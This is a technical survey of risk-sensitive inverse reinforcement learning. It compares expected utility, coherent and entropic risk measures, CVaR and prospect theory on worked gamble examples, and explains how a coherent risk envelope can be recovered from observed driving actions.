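# Which risk models fit human choices in risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

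## What is being estimated when a risk attitude is learned from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what people want from what they do. An analyst records a series of actions, assumes that the person chose them for their consequences, and estimates the cost or reward function that would explain them. Most of these methods also assume that people care only about average consequences. Risk-sensitive IRL drops this assumption and also estimates how the person evaluates uncertain outcomes. The difference matters most when a rare outcome is very bad, such as a crash while driving.

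### Decisions in sequence

Both versions of IRL start from a Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions. At each step, the world is in some state s, and the person takes an action a. They receive a reward r(s, a) or incur a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). For a driver following another car, the state might consist of both cars' positions and speeds, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The next state is uncertain because it depends on what the leading driver does. Costs come from collisions and from falling behind.

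An action is good or bad partly because of where it leads, and the standard score for it takes this into account:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Q(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the actions with the highest Q given r, while IRL infers r from observed actions.

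*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing IRL in 2000, but also shows that econometricians had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s. The advantage of estimating rewards rather than copying the recorded behaviour is that rewards may carry over to situations nobody has demonstrated. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

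People are not perfectly consistent, and a model in which everyone always takes the best action gives probability zero to any slip, so that a single odd choice refutes it. Most analysts therefore adopt the Boltzmann choice rule, also called softmax or "noisy rationality":

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, Q. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person chooses the best action more often. To fit the model, the analyst tries candidate reward functions, computes Q for each, and keeps the one that maximises the sum of log P(a | s) over the recorded choices.

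Apparent noise in a person's choices may come from rewards the analyst cannot see, rather than from error. Suppose every action carries a small extra reward that only the person sees. If these extras follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, a person who always takes the best action looks to the analyst exactly like someone following the Boltzmann rule, with a smoothed maximum in the equation for Q. Rawat and Rust give this derivation, which is the usual one in economics. A low β may therefore reflect either the person's carelessness or the analyst's missing information, and the formula is the same in both cases.

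### The risk-neutral baseline

The Q defined above is an average over random outcomes, so a person who ranks options by it is risk-neutral. If outcomes are expressed as costs, this person minimises expected cost. Studies in this field compare their models against this risk-neutral baseline.

Suppose the driver behind an erratic car faces these invented penalties. A long gap carries a penalty of 10 because the follower loses touch with the leader. A short gap carries a penalty of 100 if the leader brakes hard, which happens one time in twenty, and no penalty otherwise. The expected penalty is 5 for the short gap and 10 for the long one, so a risk-neutral driver would close up, but the driver on the recording hangs back.

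An analyst who keeps the baseline model has to change the costs. The obvious change is to add a cost for being close to another car, whatever that car does, and any added cost above 5 will reproduce the long gap. On this account, the driver prefers to keep a distance. An analyst with a risk-sensitive model can leave the costs alone and infer that the driver gives hard braking a weight of more than one in ten, at least double its actual frequency.

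The two accounts make different predictions when the leader changes. Behind a car that is certain never to brake hard, extra weight on braking has no effect, and the driver should close up. A taste for distance would remain, and if the analyst has set it above 10, the baseline predicts a long gap even behind the steadiest leader. A third account, in which the driver puts the cost of a collision above 200, is arithmetically the same as doubling the weight in this one choice, and only choices with other outcomes could distinguish the two. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, make the general criticism that under risk-neutral IRL the estimated reward has to represent both the task and the person's attitude to risk, which makes it harder to interpret and less reliable in a new setting.

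The noise in the Boltzmann rule cannot explain a tendency towards caution. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) considers a choice between $100 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the sure $100. If dollars are the reward, the Boltzmann rule gives the gamble a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4β)), which is one half when β is zero and higher when β is positive. More noise moves the prediction closer to an even split, but never makes the sure $100 the more likely choice. Noise also cannot explain a tendency towards recklessness, such as speeding up for a yellow light when the chance of a ticket or a crash makes stopping the better choice on average.

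### Expected utility and its limits

The argument about the $100 takes dollars as the reward. An analyst who may bend the scale can fit the choice easily, and this is the oldest repair. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s, holds that people maximise

Σ_i p_i u(x_i)

where x_i are the possible outcomes, p_i their probabilities and u a utility curve. With u equal to the square root, the sure $100 is worth 10 and the gamble about 9.1, so the person takes the sure thing. A curve that flattens out as outcomes improve gives risk aversion, and one that steepens gives risk seeking. A straight line gives back the baseline.

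Expected utility has many defenders as a theory of how people ought to choose, but it has done badly at describing how they do choose, mainly because it transforms outcomes into utilities but leaves probabilities unchanged. Maurice Allais devised the standard counterexample in 1953. In the first choice, people can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they can take an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice requires 0.11 u($1m) to exceed 0.10 u($5m), and the second requires the reverse.

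Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, cite the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that a utility curve bent enough to produce even slight caution over moderate stakes produces absurd caution over large ones. This is a particular problem for IRL, because the analyst may well fit the curve to everyday behaviour and then use it to predict what the person will do when a crash is possible.

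### Risk and ambiguity

In all the gambles so far, the person knows the odds. Decision theorists reserve *risk* for this case and speak of *ambiguity* when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Expected utility theory treats the two cases alike. A person who does not know the odds is supposed to form beliefs about them and then choose as before.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem shows that utilities alone cannot explain some choices. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Subjects prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball pays $10 and a black ball nothing, and they still prefer it when black pays and red does not. The first preference implies that they believe the second urn is less than half red, and the second implies that they believe it is more than half red. Singh and colleagues observe that no choice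 of utilities for the two outcomes removes this contradiction, because the distortion lies in the probabilities.

One solution is to replace the single q with a range. If the subject considers every share of red from 40 to 60 per cent possible and judges each bet by the worst share for that bet, a bet on the second urn is worth $4 whichever colour pays, and a bet on the first is worth $5. Coherent risk measures, one of the two main classes of model in this field, also take the worst case over a set of probability distributions.

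Outside the laboratory, people usually face ambiguity. A driver following an erratic car, for example, can list what the lead driver might do but doesn't know how often they do each thing. Singh and colleagues include this in their model, where the person knows how the cars respond and which disturbances are possible, but not how probable each disturbance is. A "risk attitude" fitted to behaviour in such a task will therefore mix aversion to risk with aversion to ambiguity.

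### Where the departure can enter

A model may depart from risk neutrality in how it treats outcomes, how it treats probabilities, or how it combines stages over time. Utility curves act on outcomes. Prospect theory acts on both outcomes and probabilities, scoring outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and typically raising small probabilities. Coherent risk measures act only on probabilities. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) write that standard IRL assumes one fixed distribution, while risk-sensitive IRL assumes a set of subjectively distorted ones.

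Risk attitude can also enter, less obviously, through the way rewards are combined over time. For a risk-neutral person, averaging the total reward of a whole sequence gives the same result as working through it stage by stage, because averages add up. With a curve or a distortion, the two procedures can disagree.

An example from Lazzati and Metelli shows how. A person arrives at a choice between a safe €50 and a risky action that pays €150 or nothing. Along one route the person has already earned €1,000, and along the other nothing. Most people, they expect, would gamble with the €1,000 in hand and play safe without it. Their model applies a utility curve once, to the total:

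maximise E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ]

where H is the number of steps. If the risky action pays off half the time and U is the square root, this gives the expected pattern. Starting from nothing, the safe option scores 7.1 and the risky one 6.1. Starting from €1,000, the scores are 32.4 and 32.8, and the person gambles. The choice depends on past winnings, whereas standard IRL models make it depend on the current state only.

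Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, combine the stages differently. They replace the average with a more general valuation 𝒱 and apply it afresh at every step:

𝒱[ r₀ + γ 𝒱[ r₁ + γ 𝒱[ r₂ + … ] ] ]

The person's evaluation at each step includes only rewards still to come, so the €1,000 already in the wallet has no effect and the model predicts the same choice on both routes. An analyst who picks one of these forms is therefore making a claim about human behaviour before fitting any parameters.

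### Origins of the field

For a long time, researchers studying risk in sequential decisions worked on the forward problem of finding the best actions for a given risk attitude. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published a version with exponential utility in 1972, and control engineers later added other methods, including penalties on variance and limits on the chance of bad outcomes. The engineers mostly wanted to keep a plant or a robot safe, and the designer chose the risk attitude.

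Neuroeconomists inferred risk attitudes from choices because they wanted to know how people evaluate gambles. Singh and colleagues trace the inverse problem to this literature. In 2005, Ming Hsu and colleagues scanned subjects' brains while they made risky and ambiguous choices, and described the subjects' aversion to risk and to ambiguity with parametric utility and probability-weighting models. Yun Shen and colleagues did something similar in 2014 for a sequential investment task, using utility functions whose form they had fixed in advance.

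Explicit methods for risk-sensitive IRL appeared in 2017 and took two approaches. Ratliff and Mazumdar took the rewards as given, assumed a value function of a known shape, such as that of prospect theory, and estimated its parameters with the Boltzmann rule. Singh and colleagues, extending a shorter paper from the same year, assumed only that the person uses some coherent risk measure. They estimated that measure, in some versions together with the cost function, and tried the method on ten people in a driving simulator.

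Singh and colleagues object that a utility function and risk measure are hard to fix in advance. This is a fair criticism of fixing the general shape, but Ratliff and Mazumdar do estimate the parameters within it. Ratliff and Mazumdar object that the early coherent-risk work does not separate the reward from the decision-making model, and they argue that the parameters of a value function are easier to interpret. The two groups disagree largely about what the analyst should hold fixed. Lazzati and Metelli later set out three options: estimate the risk attitude with the reward known, estimate the reward with the risk attitude known, or estimate both. They call the joint problem the most interesting and the most challenging, but their own algorithms address the case where the reward is known.

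## How do the candidate risk models differ in the choices they predict?

Two choices between losses distinguish most of the models in use. In choice (a), a person either accepts a sure loss of 12 or takes a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. In choice (b), the sure loss is 45 and the chance of losing 100 is 50 per cent. The average losses from gambling are 10 in (a) and 50 in (b), so the risk-neutral baseline predicts that the person gambles in (a) and accepts the sure loss in (b).

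Each of the other models also assigns a gamble a sure equivalent, the certain loss that the person would find just as bad. The model predicts that the person will take the sure loss on offer if it is smaller than the sure equivalent, and will gamble otherwise.

### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure ρ assigns a single number to an uncertain cost Z. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have in finance, and called measures with all four coherent. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) illustrate these properties by imagining an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit ρ(Z) before the robot operates, to cover any costs it incurs.

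- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that costs less in every kind of weather does not need a larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. A fixed fee of c raises the deposit by c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z) for any k ≥ 0. If every cost doubles, so does the deposit.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots working together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

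Artzner and colleagues' representation theorem gives these rules a common form. With finitely many outcomes, a rule has all four properties exactly when there is a closed, convex set U of probability distributions such that

ρ(Z) = max_{q in U} Σ_i q_i Z_i

The set U is the risk envelope, and the person acts on the worst expected cost over the distributions in it. Any risk measure defined this way is coherent, because an expected cost under a fixed distribution has all four properties and taking the maximum preserves them. The maximum remains subadditive because the distribution that is worst for Z + Z′ need not be the worst for Z or for Z′ alone. Proving the converse, that every coherent measure has an envelope, requires convex duality.

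When a gamble has only one possible loss, the only feature of the envelope that affects ρ is the highest probability it allows for that loss. Someone who allows for probabilities between 5 and 20 per cent in (a) assigns the gamble a cost of 20. ρ is the expected cost if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and the worst case, which is 100 in both choices, if it contains every distribution.

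The theorem determines choice (b) for anyone whose envelope contains the true probabilities, because the worst expected cost cannot then be lower than the true one. Such a person assigns the gamble a cost of at least 50 and must accept the sure loss of 45. A coherent measure can produce gambling here only if its envelope excludes the true distribution. For example, someone who is sure that the chance of loss is between 30 and 40 per cent assigns the gamble a cost of 40 and takes it. The definition that Singh and colleagues use permits such an envelope, but this person gambles because of a mistaken belief about the odds, not a taste for risk.

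### CVaR and its mixtures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the best-known coherent measure after the expectation. At level α, it is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.5, the worst half of (a) consists of the 10 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing nothing, so its CVaR is 0.1 × 100 / 0.5 = 20. In the worst half of (b), the person always loses 100, so its CVaR is 100. A person who minimizes CVaR at this level therefore takes the sure loss both times.

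The envelope of CVaR contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. A person with α = 0.5 therefore acts as though bad outcomes might be twice as likely as they are. For a loss of 100 with probability p, this gives

CVaR_α = 100 × min(1, p/α)

The person is cautious in (a) when α is below 0.83, and accepts the sure loss in (b) at every α. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) counts α from the other end, so a level of 0.95 there refers to the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

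A single α is a blunt description of anyone, because the person looks at the worst fraction α of cases and ignores the rest. Distortion risk measures, also known as spectral risk measures, soften this by averaging CVaR over many levels, with weights ν that add up to one:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα)

Majumdar and Pavone recommend distortion risk measures, which are mixtures of CVaRs, for robots. These are exactly the coherent measures that are also law invariant and comonotone additive. Law invariance means that the risk depends only on the distribution of costs, not on which events produce them. Comonotone additivity means that combining two costs that always rise and fall together does not reduce their total measured risk. If half the weight is on α = 1 and half on α = 0.5, gamble (a) is worth 15 and gamble (b) is worth 75. No distortion measure in this sense can predict gambling in (b), because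 CVaR is never below the mean and so neither is any mixture of CVaRs.

For a single possible loss, the mixture reduces to 100 × g(p), where g(p) is the ν-weighted average of min(1, p/α). Each min(1, p/α) rises linearly to 1 and then stays flat, so their average g is concave. It is steepest near zero, flattens as p increases, and is never below p.

### Entropic risk

Control engineers have long used a different formula:

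ρ(Z) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]

A positive λ makes the person cautious. At λ = 0.01, the two gambles are equivalent to sure losses of 15.9 and 62.0, so the person takes the sure loss offered both times. At λ = −0.01, the equivalents fall to 6.5 and 38.0, and the person gambles both times, since a negative λ produces risk seeking. The formula approaches the expected cost as λ goes to zero, so for small values of λ it predicts the same choices as the baseline. No single λ predicts both caution in (a) and gambling in (b), because the first requires a positive value and the second a negative one.

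Ranking options by this formula is the same as ranking them by expected utility with an exponential curve. It also has a worst-case form, which Ratliff and Mazumdar give for rewards. For costs it reads

ρ(Z) = max_q { E_q[Z] − (1/λ) H(q | p) }

where λ is positive and H, the relative entropy, measures how far q is from the true distribution p. There is no fixed envelope. The person may consider any distribution over the possible outcomes, but pays a price for its distance from the truth. In (a), with λ = 0.01, the worst case after the price raises the chance of loss from 10 to 23 per cent. The expected cost is then 23.2, the price is 7.3, and 15.9 remains.

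Under entropic risk, the penalty for a given distortion stays the same as the stakes rise, so larger stakes lead to larger distortions. With the same λ, the certainty equivalent of a 10 per cent chance of loss is 10.5 per cent of the stake when the stake is 10, 16 per cent when it is 100, and 77 per cent when it is 1,000. Singh and colleagues object to this steep rise when they apply Rabin's theorem to exponential utility. The rise also means that entropic risk is neither positively homogeneous nor subadditive. With positive λ, it belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures, which Ratliff and Mazumdar use. For these measures, the risk of a blend of two positions is never above the same blend of their risks.

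### The value function of prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, set out to describe how people do choose. In their theory, people first frame outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and then evaluate these changes with a value function. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated its shape from 25 graduate students, who compared 56 gambles with series of sure amounts. With the median parameters it is

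v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 (−x)^0.88 for losses

An exponent below 1 means that each further dollar matters a little less. For losses, this encourages gambling, because losing $100 is less than twice as bad as losing $50. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, which matters when a gamble mixes gains with losses. The median student wanted a possible win of $202 in exchange for an equal chance of losing $100. The median parameters, including those for probability given below, together imply about $274, so they do not reproduce even the median answer to every question.

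### Probability weighting

The second part of the theory replaces probabilities with decision weights. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

with δ = 0.69. The same formula with 0.61 applies to gains. It turns a 10 per cent chance of loss into a weight of 0.170 and a 50 per cent chance into 0.454, so it overweights the small probability and underweights the moderate one.

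The sure equivalent c of a chance p of losing 100 must satisfy v(−c) = w(p) v(−100). The factor 2.25 appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

c = 100 × w(p)^(1/0.88)

This is 13.4 for gamble (a) and 40.8 for gamble (b). The person therefore accepts a sure loss of 12 to avoid gamble (a), but takes gamble (b) to avoid a sure loss of 45. This result requires both parts of the theory. With the weights and a linear value function, the figures are 17.0 and 45.4, and the person accepts the sure loss both times, though only just in (b). With the curved value function and true probabilities, the figures are 7.3 and 45.5, and the person makes the same choices as the risk-neutral baseline.

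| Model | Value of (a), against 12 | Value of (b), against 45 | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 50 | gamble, sure loss |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 20 | 100 | sure loss, sure loss |
| Half expectation, half CVaR at 0.5 | 15 | 75 | sure loss, sure loss |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 | sure loss, sure loss |
| Entropic, λ = 0.01 | 15.9 | 62.0 | sure loss, sure loss |
| Entropic, λ = −0.01 | 6.5 | 38.0 | gamble, gamble |
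| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | 13.4 | 40.8 | sure loss, gamble |

The students' answers support the prediction for (b) better than the prediction for (a). Their median sure equivalent for a 50 per cent chance of losing $100 was $42. For a 10 per cent chance of loss, it was $8 when the stake was $50 and $23 when the stake was $200. These are 16 and 11.5 per $100 at stake, above and below the 12 in choice (a).

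Tversky and Kahneman describe a fourfold pattern in which people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts. Engineering papers often describe only half of this pattern. Ramasubramanian and colleagues write that people prefer a sure $500 to a 10 per cent chance of $5,000, but prefer a 10 per cent chance of losing $5,000 to a sure loss of $500. The 1992 parameters predict the opposite choice in both cases, because they make the first gamble equivalent to a sure gain of about $741 and the second to a sure loss of about $668. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) describes people as risk-seeking for gains and risk-averse for losses, which is right only when the probabilities are small.

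### The cumulative form

The 1979 theory transformed each probability separately, which leads to bad predictions when a gamble has many outcomes. Suppose that a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 is replaced by ten separate 1 per cent chances of losing 90, 91 and so on up to 99. The new gamble is better because every possible loss is smaller. But w(0.01) is 0.040, so the ten chances together receive a weight of 0.40, compared with 0.17 for the single chance. The equivalent sure loss rises from 13.4 to about 33, and the theory predicts that the person will reject the better gamble.

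Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, transforms the probability of doing at least as badly as a given outcome. For losses, the weight on outcome x_i is

π_i = w(probability of x_i or worse) − w(probability of worse than x_i)

For gains, the calculation starts from the best outcome and works down. The value of the gamble is the sum of π_i v(x_i). In the example, the ten weights now add up to w(0.1), or 0.17, and the better gamble gets the higher value.

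The cumulative form also changes which outcomes receive the extra weight. In a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of losing 200 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, the larger loss receives a weight of w(0.05) = 0.111, more than double its probability. The smaller loss receives w(0.15) − w(0.05) = 0.105, barely more than its probability of 0.10. The model therefore predicts that people overweight unlikely extreme outcomes but give little extra weight to unlikely outcomes in the middle of the range.

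Distortion measures use the same cumulative construction, with g in place of w. A coherent g stays on or above the diagonal, whereas w starts above it and then crosses below. This crossing makes a 50 per cent chance of loss seem better than it is. All 25 students had a fitted w(0.5) below one half. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also list a second common form, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η) with η between 0 and 1. Choosing this form fixes the crossing point in advance, at a probability of about 37 per cent for every value of η.

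### Reference points and stakes

In prospect theory, a choice can depend on the starting point from which the person measures gains and losses. Suppose the person in (b) already counts the 100 as lost. The sure loss of 45 then feels like a gain of 55, and the gamble feels like an even chance of gaining 100. With the 1992 parameters for gains, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 37.4, so the person takes the certain 55. The choice has reversed, although the amounts of money are the same. Coherent and entropic measures cannot predict this reversal because they are translation invariant, so adding 100 to every outcome adds 100 to the value of both options.

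Not everyone shows this dependence. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) tested undergraduates and MBA students with real payments and losses, and found that most evaluated the net payment and ignored how the experimenters had framed the loss.

Outside the laboratory, the analyst also has to choose the reference point, and that choice can remove part of the theory. Tian and colleagues set the reference point at zero and consider only positive rewards, so every outcome is a gain and loss aversion plays no role in the model.

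Ratliff and Mazumdar keep the value function but use it differently. They define the sure equivalent c of an uncertain cost Z as the solution of

E[ v(c − Z) ] = v₀

where v₀ is a fixed acceptance level. If v₀ is zero, the sure equivalent itself acts as the reference point: outcomes worse than c count as losses and better ones as gains. Every gamble is now a mixed one, and loss aversion no longer cancels. With the 1992 value function, the two gambles are worth 17.1 and 71.5, so the person takes the sure loss both times. A paper that fits "the prospect-theory value function" may therefore predict the opposite of prospect theory in (b), depending on how it uses the curve.

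Under all the coherent measures, positive homogeneity means that multiplying every amount in (a) and (b) by a thousand leaves the choices unchanged. The same is true of prospect theory with a power-shaped value function, since sure equivalents grow in proportion to the stakes. Ramasubramanian and colleagues list positive homogeneity among the properties of the prospect-theory value, but it holds for the sure equivalent and not for the value itself, which rises by a factor of only 1.84 when the outcomes double and the exponent is 0.88. Tversky and Kahneman found proportional growth a good approximation, with the sure equivalents of gains rising slightly more slowly than the stakes. However, their largest stake was $400, and they paid the students a flat fee, so nobody lost any money.

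An analyst who expects people to behave differently when the stakes are high needs a utility curve of some other shape, or entropic risk, which rises steeply. An ordinary utility curve could even reproduce caution in (a) and gambling in (b) at these stakes if it made a loss of 12 less than a tenth as bad as a loss of 100, and a loss of 45 more than half as bad. But the curve would then bend at particular amounts of money, so no single utility curve could fit a person who showed the same pattern at every stake.

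### Coherence as a standard of rationality

The main argument for coherence is that people and machines who violate it make choices that nobody would defend. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with the popular rule of minimizing the mean plus the variance. In their example, one controller leads to costs of 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and another leads to costs of 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same four disturbances. The first controller is never worse, but its higher variance gives it a score of 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot that follows the rule picks the second.

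Majumdar and Pavone also criticize value at risk, the smallest loss that a person exceeds with probability at most α. It ignores how bad the cases beyond that threshold are. At α = 0.3, it ranks a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of losing ten billion ahead of one whose worst outcome is a loss of 3, because the threshold is 1.99 for the first and 2 for the second. Value at risk also fails subadditivity. They report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced it with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk in 2014.

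Cumulative prospect theory satisfies monotonicity, so the first example does not count against it. But it violates subadditivity, and gamble (b) shows how this can lead to a larger loss. Suppose a person faces two sure losses of 45 and may exchange each for a gamble on the same coin. One gamble loses 100 on heads and the other loses 100 on tails. Someone who considers the offers separately and chooses as prospect theory predicts accepts both, and so exchanges a certain loss of 90 for a certain loss of 100. A coherent measure assigns the two gambles risks that sum to at least 100, which is more than 90, so someone who follows it will not accept both exchanges.

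This is a good reason to build a coherent robot, but a weaker one to assume that the observed person is coherent. A descriptive model has to reproduce people's mistakes, and Tversky and Kahneman classed 87 per cent of the students' responses to likely losses as risk-seeking. The axioms also had a different purpose. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) connects them with the theory of preferences, but starts from the practical problem of how regulators and financial institutions should quantify the downside risk of a position.

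Coherence is open to dispute even as a standard. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity as a change of units, such as counting in cents instead of dollars, but the axiom also covers a real loss a hundred times larger. A person whom that loss would ruin has good reason to be more careful. The defence also assumes that costs are in money, whereas in IRL the analyst often has to infer the costs, and a driver's penalty for falling behind has no natural unit. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity has a clear meaning when a robot cannot perform two parts of a task separately, such as keeping its torso upright and its gaze on a target.

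The risk model affects what an analyst will conclude about a person who is cautious in (a) and gambles in (b). CVaR reproduces the caution only if α is below 0.83, but it then values gamble (b) at more than 60, which is further from the observed choice than the risk-neutral 50. Because lowering α improves the fit to (a) and worsens the fit to (b), the fitted α will be a compromise, and the Boltzmann rule will treat the remaining misfit as noise.

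## How is a coherent risk measure recovered from observed actions?

An analyst who fits CVaR chooses the shape of the risk measure in advance and estimates one number, α. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), Majumdar, Singh and colleagues proposed estimating the whole risk envelope instead. Their method starts with every possible probability distribution and removes those that the person's actions rule out. Singh and colleagues proved that the method's predictions converge to the person's actions under certain conditions, but when people plan over several uncertain events, they had to replace the method with a statistical fit.

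### What one action rules out

Suppose that the analyst knows the costs and the person makes a single decision. Let g_i(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s if outcome i occurs. A person with risk envelope U solves

min_a max_{q in U} Σ_i q_i g_i(s, a)

The inner maximum is the coherent risk of the action, and the person chooses the action with the lowest risk. The analyst observes that action and must infer U from it.

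Take a driver who is choosing a following distance. The ideal gap is 4 car lengths if the leader brakes and 1 if it does not, and the cost is the square of the distance from the ideal. A driver who gives braking a weight of q has an expected cost of

q(a − 4)² + (1 − q)(a − 1)²

which is lowest at a = 1 + 3q. If the driver leaves a gap of 2.2, the weight on braking must be 0.4.

With two outcomes, an envelope is a range of weights on braking, and here 0.4 is its upper end. At a gap of 2.2, the cost is 3.24 if the leader brakes and 1.44 if it does not. Braking is the worse outcome, so the worst distribution in the range gives braking the most weight. The analyst can therefore rule out every weight above 0.4. The lower end is still unknown, because the driver would leave the same gap whether the range ran from 0 to 0.4 or from 0.39 to 0.4.

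| Chosen gap | Implied weight on braking | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.1 | above 0.1 |
| 2.2 | 0.4 | above 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 3.1 | 0.7 | below 0.7 |

Above 2.5, the driver loses more if the leader does not brake, so the cut removes low weights. At 2.5, the driver loses the same amount either way. A driver whose range extends to both sides of 0.5 always chooses this gap as a hedge, so the analyst learns nothing about how wide the range is.

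With more outcomes, the analyst needs a general procedure. The set of all distributions over the outcomes is the probability simplex, which is a line segment for two outcomes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the envelope is a polytope inside the simplex, a convex shape with finitely many flat faces. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. For an observed action a*, they solve

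τ′ = max_q Σ_i q_i g_i(s, a*), subject to Σ_i q_i ∂g_i/∂a = 0 at a*

where q can be any distribution in the simplex. The constraint applies to each component of the action, such as steering and acceleration. It requires that a small change in a* would not reduce the expected cost under q. (If a control is already at its limit, an inequality replaces the equation.) The objective and the constraints are linear in q, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The analyst then keeps only the distributions with

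Σ_i q_i g_i(s, a*) ≤ τ′

This inequality defines a halfspace, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. For the gap of 2.2, the constraint is −3.6q + 2.4(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 0.4 and τ′ = 2.16. The inequality 3.24q + 1.44(1 − q) ≤ 2.16 then reduces to q ≤ 0.4, as before.

If the observed action a* was optimal, the cut removes no part of the true envelope U. Some distribution in U, possibly a mixture of several equally bad ones, both attains the worst expected cost at a* and satisfies the first-order condition. The linear program's search includes this distribution, so τ′ cannot be lower than the person's true worst-case cost. No distribution in U has a higher expected cost than that at a*, so the cut keeps them all.

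The cut can be very loose when there are many outcomes and few controls. Suppose the leader may also accelerate, in which case the ideal gap is 0. A gap of 2.2 is then consistent with a weight of 0.4 on braking and none on accelerating, or with 0.55 on braking and 0.45 on accelerating. The linear program selects the combination with the higher expected cost, so τ′ rises to 3.96 and the cut removes only distributions that put a lot of weight on accelerating. It does not remove certain braking, even though a driver who was sure of it would leave a gap of 4, because a driver guarding against both certain braking and a 53 per cent chance of acceleration would also choose 2.2.

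Each observed action adds a cut, and the distributions that remain after all the cuts form an outer approximation of the envelope U. The analyst can tighten later cuts by running the linear program over only the remaining distributions. To predict a new action, the analyst solves the person's decision problem with the outer approximation in place of U, which treats the person as being as cautious as the cuts allow.

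*Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Li, 2016) instead selects the convex risk function closest to a reference function, such as CVaR at a given level, from all those under which the observed decisions are optimal. Where the decisions do not determine the risk function, Li's estimate stays near the reference, whereas pruning leaves the envelope as wide as possible. This difference matters most when there are few observations, because the accuracy of Li's predictions then depends on how good the reference is, while pruning needs no reference but starts from the worst case.

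### When the predictions converge

Singh and colleagues' convergence theorem covers the single decision with known costs. It has these conditions:

- The cost of each outcome is strictly convex in the action, so that it curves upwards everywhere, and it changes continuously with the state.
- For each outcome, the actions that cost less than any given amount form a bounded set.
- The analyst sees optimal actions in infinitely many states, and these states are dense in some compact, convex region, meaning that they come arbitrarily close to every state in it.

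Under these conditions, the envelope that remains in the limit predicts the person's action correctly at every state in the region.

The proof first shows that each cut makes the estimate reproduce the action just observed. The distribution that solves the linear program remains after the cut and is now the worst one left at a*. Because costs are convex, a* is the best action against this distribution, so no other action can have a lower worst-case cost. Strict convexity makes the best action unique and continuous in the state and the envelope. Any state in the region has observed states arbitrarily close to it, so the prediction there must also be right. Singh and colleagues leave the case of non-convex costs open, where the outer approximation remains valid but its predictions may not converge.

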